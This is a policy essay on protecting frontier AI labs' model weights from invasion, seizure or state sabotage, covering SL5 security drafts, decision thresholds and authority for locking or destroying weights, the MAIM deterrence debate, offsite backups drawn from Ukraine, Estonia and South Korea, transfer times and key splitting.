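The draft already allows a lab to protect itself against losing one building by setting up a second enclave in another region and sending the weights there on an encrypted drive. The second enclave would have to meet every SL5 requirement, however, so a lab could not improvise one in the last weeks before an invasion.

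Other standards are being developed. NIST has released a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centres, SP 800-239, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adapting an established standard until there is one made for AI. It also points out that decisions about containing an attack are harder in an AI data centre because lost computing time is so expensive. A lab deciding whether to shut down a site before a possible invasion would have to weigh the same expense.

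### What the labs have promised

The leading labs promise in their safety policies to strengthen security as their models become more dangerous. RAND noted in 2024 that these policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. The versions in force during 2025 were more specific, though in different ways.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy named the most types of attacker. The security standard Anthropic applied to its strongest models from May 2025 was meant to stop most theft attempts by criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, as well as broad, untargeted hacking by states. It left out state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND security levels for different dangerous capabilities, and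 so adopted RAND's descriptions of attackers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed types of protection, such as layered defences and restricted access, but did not sort attackers into levels.

None of these 2025 policies sets out what the company would do in a war or if a government seized one of its sites. Anthropic's policy comes closest to covering an armed attack because it mentions terrorists, but it does so in the context of theft. The companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic adopted a new version in February 2026, so a planner should check the current wording.

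Support for SL5 among the labs' security staff does not commit the labs to meeting it. Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for their contributions, but note that these contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document. However, a lab may have a private plan for responding to an attack on its sites, and would have good reason not to publish the evacuation routes or the names of the people who hold the keys.

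### Protecting what people know

A lab could protect its weights and still lose the knowledge of how to make better ones. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the RAND levels to algorithmic insights, using the judgements of 20 experts. They list 44 attack vectors. The six new ones include looking over someone's shoulder at a screen, drawing secrets out of people in conversation and recruiting former employees. Like the earlier work on weights, their report is about confidentiality. It discusses military takeover in two sentences, which repeat the example of Myanmar.

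The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the secrets among groups so that few people know all of them. At the second level, people informally share secrets only with those who need to know. By the fourth level, encryption separates the groups' files, and by the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups. The experts broadly agreed that compartments are needed. Those from the intelligence world mostly thought that costly physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were also essential, but some cybersecurity specialists were sceptical.

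Compartmentalizing knowledge would also help in an invasion, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not discuss this. Someone who knows only one part of a training method cannot reveal the rest under interrogation. But if only five people understand that part and all five are captured or killed, the lab may lose it. A lab could reduce this risk by keeping a sealed written record in another country, but a spy could steal that record.

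The strictest measures could make a capture worse. The fifth level bans remote work on the most sensitive insights, restricts travel and provides for living quarters on site. These rules make it harder for a foreign agent to befriend a researcher at a conference, but they also put the people with the most valuable knowledge in one place, where a single missile or raid could kill or capture them all. A lab that adopts these rules in an exposed country would need to decide beforehand when to lift them, so that the rules do not prevent staff from evacuating.

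### Is an invasion the company's problem?

There are good reasons to leave invasion out of a security framework. Most frontier labs are American, and a foreign army is very unlikely to capture a data centre in Texas, while thieves try to get into companies' networks all the time. If a lab's staff can still be tricked into giving up their passwords, its security team should fix that before planning for an invasion.

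Defending territory is also the state's job. No company could afford an army, and most countries would not let it have one. Security researchers already look to government for help with far smaller threats than invasion. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 because the threats include sophisticated state hackers.

These arguments are much weaker for data centres abroad. Iranian drones have already hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf, and Stargate UAE would be within range of the same weapons. Labs also increasingly run their models on other companies' machines. Anthropic has had partnerships with all three major American cloud providers since November 2025, according to elsiejang1's newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. The American army might not defend a site in another country, and the host state might seize it itself.

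Even in a lab's home country, the state can provide only part of the protection. Soldiers can hold a road or shoot down a drone, but they don't know which drives hold the weights or who has the keys, and they don't decide whether a second copy exists. Only the lab can make these arrangements, and it has to do so before the fighting starts. The frameworks are right not to require companies to fight off an army, but they should cover what a company would do if its own government failed to stop one, since much of the preparation costs little compared with a data centre.

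The sites most exposed to war may fall outside the strictest standard, the SL5 draft, which covers models that a lab trains and uses internally on a network with no public connections. Many data centres abroad serve customers, so they need public connections and must hold the weights. Before sending a model to such a site, a lab should ask whether it could tolerate the host state, or whoever next controls the territory, keeping a copy.

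## Deciding when to act and who may give the order

The published frameworks do not cover when a threatened lab should begin to act or who may order it to. Managers who leave both questions until a crisis will have to answer them with poor information and perhaps no working telephones. Emergency planners avoid this by agreeing in advance on triggers, which are events that each start a set step of the plan.

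*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government write triggers into its plans for AI emergencies, such as the theft of a powerful model, and hold regular drills. Its scenarios do not include a lab in a war zone. American embassies are a closer working example, because they have to decide when to pull people out of a country that might be about to collapse. Each embassy keeps an emergency plan with checklists and decision points for an evacuation, according to *Embassy Evacuations* (2017), a report by the US government's auditors, GAO. GAO examined 20 plans that the State Department had approved and found only two with every key section up to date. It also reported that people found the plans too long and cumbersome to use in an emergency, so a lab's list of triggers should probably fit on one page.

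### Steps and warning signs

A lab can take a reversible step on a weak warning sign, because the worst outcome is some lost business, but it needs much stronger evidence before it destroys the only copy of a model. The table lists steps from easiest to hardest to undo. The warning signs and the people who would give each order are suggestions, since no lab appears to have published such a list.

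| Step | How to undo it | Possible trigger | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new deployments to the site | Resume within hours | Home government advises its citizens to leave | Security chief |
| Withdraw the keys | Send them back within hours | Troops mass near the border | Security chief or a deputy |
| Send staff home | Recall them over days or weeks, though some may not return | Embassies evacuate, or airlines announce their last flights | Site manager |
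| Shut the site | Restart over several days | Fighting within a day's drive | Any two of five named people |
| Destroy the last copy | Impossible; the lab must train the model again | Troops close to the building and no other way to keep the weights from them | Chief executive or a named successor, with a second person on site |

The steps depend on one another. Withdrawing the keys does not protect the weights on machines that are still running, so the lab also has to switch those machines off. If it sends everyone home first, there may be nobody left to do this, so it needs a small volunteer crew or a tested remote switch. Staff in danger should leave without waiting for the earlier steps in the table, even if the weights are not yet secure.

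A good trigger is an event that nobody can dispute. An embassy evacuation is much better than "tensions are rising", which is useless, because anyone can check whether an evacuation has happened and the government that ordered it has intelligence a company lacks. It is still an unreliable sign of war. GAO's *State Department* (2007) counted more than 270 evacuations since 1988, about fourteen a year, for reasons that included natural disasters and disease outbreaks as well as war. An evacuation is therefore a reasonable trigger for steps that do little harm if the alarm is false, but a very bad one for destroying anything.

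### The threshold

Suppose a step costs C and would prevent a loss of L if an enemy captured the site. The lab pays C whether or not the capture happens. If it does nothing, it loses L with probability p, so its expected loss is p × L. Acting is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C / L

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose capture would cost $20 billion, and locking the site, which means withdrawing the keys and shutting down the machines, would cost $20 million in lost business. Locking is then worthwhile if the chance of capture is above 0.1%, which is $20 million divided by $20 billion. Destroying the only copy of the model would cost $2 billion, so its threshold is 10%. If the chance of capture is 1%, the lab should lock the site but not destroy the weights.

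Nobody can tell a 0.1% chance of capture from a 0.3% chance, so the useful result is the hundredfold gap between the two thresholds. That gap would still be large even if the figures contained large errors.

A safe second copy changes the calculation more than anything else. Destroying the local copy then costs only the downtime and the work of restoring the model, say $50 million, and the threshold falls from 10% to 0.25%. The step at the bottom of the table is so hard to justify mainly because it concerns the last copy.

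Much of the harm from a captured model might fall on people outside the company, so a company that considers only its own losses might act later than a government would want. If its share of the $20 billion is $5 billion, for example, it will wait for a 0.4% chance before locking the site and a 40% chance before destroying the only copy.

The formula also assumes that the step always works. If locking the site prevents the loss only half the time, perhaps because the captor can force someone to hand over the keys, the threshold doubles to 0.2%.

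On paper, locking a site can be worth it even when the warning is almost always false. Suppose a warning sign is false 499 times out of 500. Locking the site all 500 times would cost $10 billion in total and prevent one loss of $20 billion. Responding each time by destroying the only copy of the weights would cost a total of $1 trillion. In practice, no company would lock a site 500 times. Customers would leave after the first few, which would raise the cost of locking, and guards would respond more slowly after a dozen false alarms. The lab can require two unrelated signs before taking the more expensive steps, or make locking cheaper by arranging for another site to take over the work.

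The formula also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more, which a lab often has. Suppose the chance of capture has reached 50%, far above the 10% threshold, but the army is two days away and erasing the weights takes ten minutes. Erasing the only copy now costs $2 billion for certain. If the lab waits until it knows whether the troops are coming, it will have to erase half the time, at an expected cost of $1 billion. The troops might also arrive before anyone can act, and each percentage point of that risk adds $180 million to the expected cost, because the lab would lose $20 billion instead of $2 billion. Waiting is therefore better as long as that risk is below about 5.6%.

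Short warning, however, is a reason to act earlier. In a coup or an airborne landing, soldiers may reach the lab as soon as the first certain sign appears. A lab that needs twelve hours to shut down cannot use a trigger that comes six hours before they arrive, however reliable it is, and has to act on an earlier, weaker one. A faster shutdown would let the lab wait for better evidence.

A captured model is also worth less as freely downloadable models catch up. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them were about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Suppose the loss from capture falls from $20 billion to $2 billion once anyone can download an equally good model. The probability of capture that justifies locking the site then rises from 0.1% to 1%. If destroying the only copy still cost $2 billion,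 no probability of capture would justify it. But the owner can also do without an old model more easily, so that cost would fall too, and the threshold for destroying the copy might hardly change.

An average gap can mislead because the gap varies by skill. Epoch AI, a research group, found in October 2026 that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so a model that is good at hacking stays dangerous for longer than the average suggests. An unreleased model may be further ahead than public comparisons show. A lab should update these estimates whenever it finishes a model or a rival releases one.

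### Always and never

The American political scientist Peter Feaver described the basic problem of nuclear command as the always/never dilemma. A state needs its weapons to always work when its leaders give a valid order, and never otherwise. An essay from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) describes this as a balance between positive and negative control.

Measures that help ensure weapons can be used when needed tend to make unwanted use more likely, and vice versa. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, gives the example of leaders who let lower-level commanders fire without asking, which allows a faster response to an attack but makes an unwanted launch more likely. Extra layers of approval make an unwanted launch less likely, but an enemy may then be able to disable the whole arsenal by killing the few people who must approve.

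An order to destroy the weights can fail in the same two ways as an order to use nuclear weapons. It may not get through when soldiers have reached the site, or someone may destroy the weights because of a rumour. Unlike a nuclear commander, a lab also has a reversible option, which is to lock the site and unlock it the next day. The lab can therefore accept some false alarms to make sure a site is locked in time, but give priority to preventing mistakes when the order is to destroy.

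A two-person rule, like the one in the draft SL5 standard, fails when somebody is missing. Suppose each approver has a 70% chance of being reachable in a crisis. A rule that requires two particular people works 49% of the time, while a rule that accepts any two of five works about 97% of the time. But a larger group also gives an enemy more people to threaten or bribe. If each has a 5% chance of giving way, the chance that the enemy gets two approvals rises from 0.25% to about 2.3%. Both calculations assume that what happens to one approver doesn't affect the others, which is false if they all live in the same city, so some should live in another country. Russia's stricter procedure for using nuclear weapons requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together, according to Arceneaux. Copying it would make a lab's order harder for an enemy to force,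 but one missing approver could prevent the lab from giving the order at all.

Leaders can also delegate the authority to give orders in advance. Every nuclear state has to delegate at some point, because soldiers fire the missiles, so Arceneaux classifies states by when they do it. Some delegate in peacetime, some early in a crisis and some only late, after serious fighting. Delegating late is the safest against accidents and escalation, but it leaves a state more vulnerable to a first strike. Delegating early in a crisis means handing over control just as everyone becomes confused about what is happening.

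A lab's site manager can always have the power to lock the site. It is harder to decide who should have the power to destroy the last copy of a model. A commander about to be overrun may fire his weapons to avoid losing them, and a site manager who hears shooting may likewise wipe a model that was safely locked. As a compromise, the chief executive could delegate the power to destroy it when a crisis begins, for 48 hours at a time, and only for use if troops enter the grounds. This can also fail if communications go down before the chief executive sends the message. The company should at least have a written order of succession, with the people on it in different places, so that it can still act if the chief executive is on a long flight.

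Staff on site who lose contact with headquarters can't tell a broken cable from a captured headquarters, so the plan has to settle beforehand what they will do. Locking the site is the sensible response. If staff carried on as normal, an attacker would gain by cutting the cable, and if they destroyed the weights, an accident such as a ship's anchor breaking the cable could cost the company $2 billion. When contact returns, staff need a way to check who is calling, because AI can now imitate a chief executive's voice and an enemy could use a forged order to have the weights destroyed without attacking the site. Codes issued in advance are better for this than recognising the caller.

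Automatic triggers still work if everyone is dead, asleep or under arrest. For instance, the lab could issue keys that expire after 24 hours unless headquarters renews them, and program the machines to shut down when the keys expire. However, accidents will cause most shutdowns. If accidents cut the link to headquarters for 24 hours once every two years, and a capture would cut it once every 200 years, about 1% of shutdowns will be due to a capture. By the earlier thresholds, that is enough to justify locking the site but far too little to justify destroying the only copy. An enemy could also jam the link every few weeks to keep the site out of service. The lab would then need people who can override the system, and someone could threaten them.

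### Mutual sabotage between AI powers

A rival state might attack a lab because of the model it is training, even without a wider war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, and that fear of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would survive and retaliate.

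Their argument starts with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task. A state that alone possessed it might build weapons no rival could resist, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. A rival that expects either outcome would rather sabotage the project than wait. It would probably start with covert interference in training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. If each side knows the other can and will do this, neither gains by racing for dominance. The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

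The first big disagreement is over whether rivals could see the AI advances they are supposed to react to. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats reliable observation as the central difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds the reasoning circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

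Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state crosses a usable red line when it has a very large number of AIs design the next generation of AI with no human researchers involved. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and interfere. They add that vague red lines can also deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack without saying how severe, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold.

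The second dispute is whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it. MIRI notes that developers can go back to the last good checkpoint, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other and both continued more slowly. The attacks of 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. Repairs took months, but data survived wherever the owners had a copy out of reach. A delay of a few months might still decide a close race.

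Critics also doubt the threat itself. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make this case in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's response to the proposal, and Mazarr restates its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also warn that each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would bring these dangers, with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce them.

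The critics have the stronger argument that sabotage would not keep the peace, and an unstable arrangement puts labs in more danger. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, and more likely as a way for a state to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from getting one. Covert sabotage costs much less than war and seems the more realistic worry. The threat of sabotage also means that some warning signs come from inside the company. A lab about to hand over all its research to AI systems should tighten security that week, even if nothing in the news suggests an attack.

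### Could protecting a lab provoke an attack?

Rivals that rely on being able to sabotage an AI project may see efforts to protect it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares such restraint to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. It also suggests building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

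Nuclear history gives this fear some support. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, warns that the steps states take to protect their arsenals in a crisis can themselves be dangerous, and Arceneaux notes that an adversary may see greater readiness as a sign of hostile intent. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* says that making forces harder to destroy may on balance reduce the risk of nuclear war, but that rivals tend to assume the worst about the effort.

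Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. He thinks peace held because neither side could win by striking first, so hiding, dispersing and hardening AI sites should make an attack less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience as a deterrent.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show what is at stake. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

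V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it does not, and I is a fixed cost. With I at 1 and D at 100, a strike that is 90% sure to succeed is worthwhile if the prize exceeds about 12. If the chance of success is 10%, the prize has to exceed 910. A lab cannot retaliate with missiles, so its own contribution to D may be close to zero. Hardening still helps, because even with D at zero, cutting the chance of success from 90% to 10% raises the threshold from about 1.1 to 10. The paper reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about a race to build human-level AI. It argues that a player who waits does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so even the prospect of an enormous disaster does not deter anyone.

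The formula leaves out time. If a rival expects its chance of success to drop from 90% to 10% when the lab finishes its new bunker, it has a reason to strike before then. This is the best argument against burying a training campus, which takes years to build and is visible to satellites throughout. The argument has little force against an encrypted copy of the weights, which a lab can make in an afternoon without outsiders noticing. The copy is also less alarming to a rival, because it preserves an existing model and doesn't help the lab train a stronger one.

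Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state falling behind could steal its rival's model to keep up. Very good security against theft would remove that option and could leave only sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to both hacking and sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and be "dangerously unstable". Labs still have to protect their weights, so reassuring rivals is a job for governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by making adversaries more confident that it would not use powerful AI to dominate them. Gekker and colleagues want the United States to plan in detail, and largely in secret, how it would respond to the theft of weights or an attack on AI infrastructure, for instance with sanctions. Its public warning to rivals would be short and deliberately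 less specific.

A lab mostly controls when it acts. Trucking accelerators out of a data centre during a border crisis could lead an invader who wants the site intact to come sooner, while moving them a year earlier would attract little attention. Frequent drills also help, because outsiders have less reason to be alarmed by a real shutdown if the site shuts down for practice every few months. If a crisis has already begun, the lab should first take the steps that nobody can see, starting with the keys.

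## Keeping copies of the weights abroad

A lab that keeps a copy of its weights in another country can lock, abandon or wipe a threatened site without losing the model. No lab has publicly described moving weights out of a war zone. The closest precedent is Ukraine, which sent much of its government's data abroad in 2022 during Russia's invasion.

### Ukraine's evacuation of government data

Until February 2022, Ukrainian law barred government bodies from keeping data in the public cloud, that is, on computers that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out to many customers. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that a week before the invasion the government still ran entirely on servers in its own buildings, within reach of missiles and artillery. Parliament changed the law on 17 February. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, recalled in dev.ua's *The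 government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services* that his ministry had expected Russia to attack information systems first.

The legal question remained open after the vote. On 12 March the cabinet allowed authorities to put their systems in clouds outside Ukraine, and on 15 March parliament backed a further law on copies of public registers. The ministry announced only on 16 March that state bodies could now use the cloud, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky signs law on cloud services*. That month a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, Victor Zhora, described moving systems abroad as only a "Plan B or C" that still needed regulatory changes, SABC News reported. Plan A was to protect them inside Ukraine, and officials were shipping equipment and backups to safer regions. Ukraine was still sorting out its permissions three weeks into the war, so a lab that needs an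 export licence or a regulator's consent to send weights abroad should get it in peacetime.

On Thursday 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, Amazon's Liam Maxwell had lunch with Ukraine's ambassador in London, and they wrote out a list of the most essential data with pen and paper. It included the population register, land ownership, tax and bank records, and anti-corruption databases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). By Saturday morning a set of Amazon's Snowballs, rugged storage devices the size of a suitcase, had reached Kraków in Poland, and by early Sunday they were in Ukraine, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future*. Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022) mentions three devices, sent from Dublin. Technicians loaded each Snowball with up to 80 terabytes of encrypted data and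 shipped it back to Amazon at a place Maxwell would not name. They also sent much of the data out over secure networks.

By the fourth month of the war, Amazon had taken in more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies. PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes from 3,500 servers in less than 45 days. Microsoft helped 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies for free. Its report says that transferring many of the central government's most important systems took up to ten weeks. Microsoft's president later said that 16 of 17 ministries moved "within days", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Ukraine conflict is 'the first hybrid war'*, but planners should rely on the ten-week figure.

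An early Russian cruise missile attack hit a government data centre. Ukraine's deputy digital minister, George Dubinskiy, said the data was already in a cloud in another country by then, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Amid Russian invasion, Ukrainian government moves data to Poland*. Most of these accounts come from companies that sell cloud services or from a ministry that was grateful to receive them free. Chatham House, a British think tank that doesn't sell cloud services, also calls Amazon's support crucial to the evacuation, but describes it as a last-minute measure.

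### What Ukraine left behind

The evacuation saved data but did not keep everything running. The buildings, generators and most of the servers stayed where they were. According to the OECD, Ukraine suspended its electronic public services at the start of the war and restored almost all of them over time. GigaLaw's *Ukrainian Government Officials Start Storing Data Outside Country* reports that by June 2022 the government had moved, or was still discussing moving, about 150 registers or their backups abroad. In the fourth month of the war, Amazon still had 100 government migrations in progress.

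The original files could stay behind too, where Russian troops might read them. That risk is tolerable for a land register. Maxwell worried that occupiers would hand out other people's land, and a copy abroad still proves who owned what. A lab cannot accept the same risk with its weights, so it also needs a way to keep occupiers from getting the original.

Distance does not stop hackers either. In December 2024 a cyberattack took most of Ukraine's state registers offline, and officials went back to recording births, marriages and deaths on paper, according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Ukraine’s state registers disrupts marriage registration, real estate deals*.

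Weights are far easier to move than Ukraine's data because they take up much less space. Ukraine's 10 petabytes would hold 5,000 models of two terabytes each, and a single Snowball would hold 40. But finding a safe host is harder. The countries and companies that took in Ukraine's registers had little use for them, while almost anyone with enough chips could use a frontier model. A lab therefore has to trust its hosts much more than Ukraine did, or make sure that they cannot read the weights.

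Ukraine's rules on where backups may be kept are worth copying. The March 2022 law allowed backups on drives in Ukrainian embassies or in foreign clouds, but not in occupied territory, Russia, states under sanctions or states allied with them, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*. The copies could stay abroad until six months after martial law ended. In 2025 the government decided that data could remain in foreign clouds after the war, and the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine reported a decision requiring agencies to keep backups at home too. A lab could write down which countries it rules out, how long a copy may stay abroad and who checks that the host has destroyed it afterwards.

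### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia, a small state on Russia's border that runs most of its public services online, had arranged to keep copies of its data abroad years before it needed them. In June 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg to set up a data embassy, a state's data centre on foreign soil with treaty protection much like an embassy's. Estonia chose ten strategic datasets to back up there, according to e-Estonia (2020). Patrick Houtsch, the head of Luxembourg's government computing centre, told Euronews (2019) that a public cloud would not have given Estonia the same guarantees of protection or certainty about where its information was.

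The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) exempts the premises from search and seizure. No Luxembourg official, soldier or police officer may enter without Estonia's approval. The data counts as Estonian state archives, and the equipment is immune from every form of legal process. Luxembourg must protect the premises as well as it protects its own. Either side can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, which gives Estonia time to move its data elsewhere.

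The protection has gaps. Under the treaty, Estonia is presumed to have agreed to let people in during a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg supplies the building, so it could stop the service without touching a server. Disputes go to three arbitrators, but Estonia might wait months for a tribunal after a breach, because the two sides have three months to agree on the arbitrators before either can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint them. According to an explanatory memorandum, the centre is not legally an embassy and the treaty gives no immunity to people, so an engineer working there has no special protection from arrest.

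The treaty also covers the possibility that Estonia's government disappears. If Luxembourg cannot identify Estonia's authorised representative when the agreement ends, it must guard the data like its own archives and hand it over only to a legal representative of Estonia. This works well if an occupier installs a puppet government that Luxembourg refuses to recognise, but less well if two factions both have a plausible claim, because Luxembourg then has to choose between them.

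An AI company could not set up a data embassy on its own. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg protects what the Estonian state stores, and companies do not sign treaties, so the lab's home government would have to negotiate the agreement and probably take custody of the copy. Other states can follow Estonia's model. Monaco, which covers about two square kilometres and has nowhere safe to put a backup, signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. But nobody has tested the arrangement with an asset that the host badly wants, so a lab that used a data embassy should still encrypt the weights and keep the key from the host.

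### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea lost government data in an accidental fire on 26 September 2025 at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre that runs much of the state's computing. State auditors found that two unlicensed subcontractors had been replacing batteries without switching off the power to the rack, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

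The fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat. Only one of the 96 had no backup, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. That system, G-Drive, held officials' working files, and 858 terabytes were lost. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) puts the number of officials who lost files at about 191,000, while *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025) puts it at 750,000. The stated reason for the missing backup was that G-Drive's storage was too large and too slow to back up elsewhere. Eleven Snowballs could have held all the data, though keeping such a copy up to date would have been more work.

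The other 95 systems had backups, yet the government needed 95 days to restore everything, as The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports. A backup preserves data, but restoring service also requires machines to run it on. Only 28 of the 647 systems had standby servers ready to take over, and none of those 28 was among the 96 that burned. In September 2026 the auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won, about $260 million, nearly six times the centre's own estimate. By the end of 2025, parliament had already approved 343.4 billion won for recovery systems and for gradually moving out of the ageing site.

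Security rules made the fire more likely to do damage. Five months earlier, an official had turned away fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone. A lab that keeps its weights in sealed rooms and escorts every visitor could easily turn inspectors away too. If it has only one copy of the weights, an electrician's mistake can do as much harm as a missile. Amazon's customers in the Gulf and South Korean officials both lost the data they had stored only at the damaged sites.

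### How long a transfer takes

The time to send a model over a network is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. There are eight bits in a byte, so a two-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits. At 100 gigabits per second, the transfer takes

16,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000,000 = 160 seconds

A copy of an unfinished training run is larger than a copy of a finished model because it also includes the running averages that the training software keeps for every weight. Without them, the lab cannot resume smoothly from where it stopped. With common methods, a full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight instead of two, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights.

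| Speed of the link | Finished model, 2 terabytes | Training checkpoint, 14 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 19 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 3 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 13 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 3.5 years |

These best-case figures assume that nobody else is using the link and that nothing interrupts the transfer. Even so, a lab with ordinary fast connections could send a finished model abroad in the time it takes to evacuate the building. PrivatBank moved 4 petabytes in 45 days during wartime, an average of about 8 gigabits per second. At that rate, two terabytes would take a little over half an hour.

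A site with the best protection against theft cannot send its weights abroad quickly over the network when an invasion begins. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues caps the speed at which data can leave a weight enclave, and at an illustrative one megabit per second, the transfer would take more than six months. A switch that lifts the cap in an emergency would remove most of its protection, because a thief who found the switch or an insider who faked an emergency could copy the weights out in minutes.

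The remaining option is encrypted drives, which the draft allows for large transfers. If copying runs at one gigabyte per second and the drive then travels six hours by car, the transfer takes about six and a half hours. That is equivalent to a link of roughly 680 megabits per second, about 680 times the speed of the capped network. The transfer fails if the two authorised people needed to approve the copy aren't there, if nobody can drive, or if the border is closed. If soldiers stop the car and take the drive, they cannot read it unless the key is in the car too.

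It is much safer to send the copy before a crisis. A finished model needs only one journey, because its weights no longer change. For a model still in training, the lab has to decide how often to send a new checkpoint. For example, a hypothetical training run lasts 100 days and costs $2 billion, or $20 million a day, with a 1% chance of losing the site during the run. If the lab sent a copy every 30 days, it would lose 15 days of work on average if it lost the site, so the expected loss is 1% of $300 million, or $3 million. With weekly copies, the expected loss falls to $0.7 million. The weekly schedule needs about eleven more journeys, so it is worthwhile only if each costs less than roughly $200,000, including the risk that someone steals a drive on the way.

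### Splitting the key between countries

Anyone who obtains both an encrypted copy held abroad and its key can read the weights, and the copy is useless if the key is lost. Key sharing splits the key among several holders so that a set number of them must cooperate to use it. With three-of-five sharing, any three holders can rebuild the key, but two holders together cannot learn anything about it.

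The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. It relies on the fact that three points determine a quadratic curve and two do not. The lab writes down the curve

y = key + ax + bx²

with a and b chosen at random, and gives each holder one point on it. To keep the numbers within a fixed range, every result is replaced by its remainder after division by a prime number. Real systems use primes almost 80 digits long, but 11 will do for an example. If the key is 5, a is 3 and b is 2, the holders at x = 1 to 5 receive 10, 8, 10, 5 and 4. Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the key by calculating

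3 × 10 − 3 × 8 + 10 = 16

which leaves a remainder of 5. If a captor has only the first two shares, the third could be any number from 0 to 10, and each possibility gives a different key. The captor is no better off than someone guessing with no shares at all, however fast its computers are.

| Holders affected | If their shares are destroyed | If an enemy copies their shares |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any three of the other four can rebuild the key | The enemy learns nothing |
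| Two | The other three can rebuild it, but all must take part | The enemy still learns nothing, but needs only one more |
| Three | The key is gone and the copy is unreadable for good | The enemy can rebuild the key |

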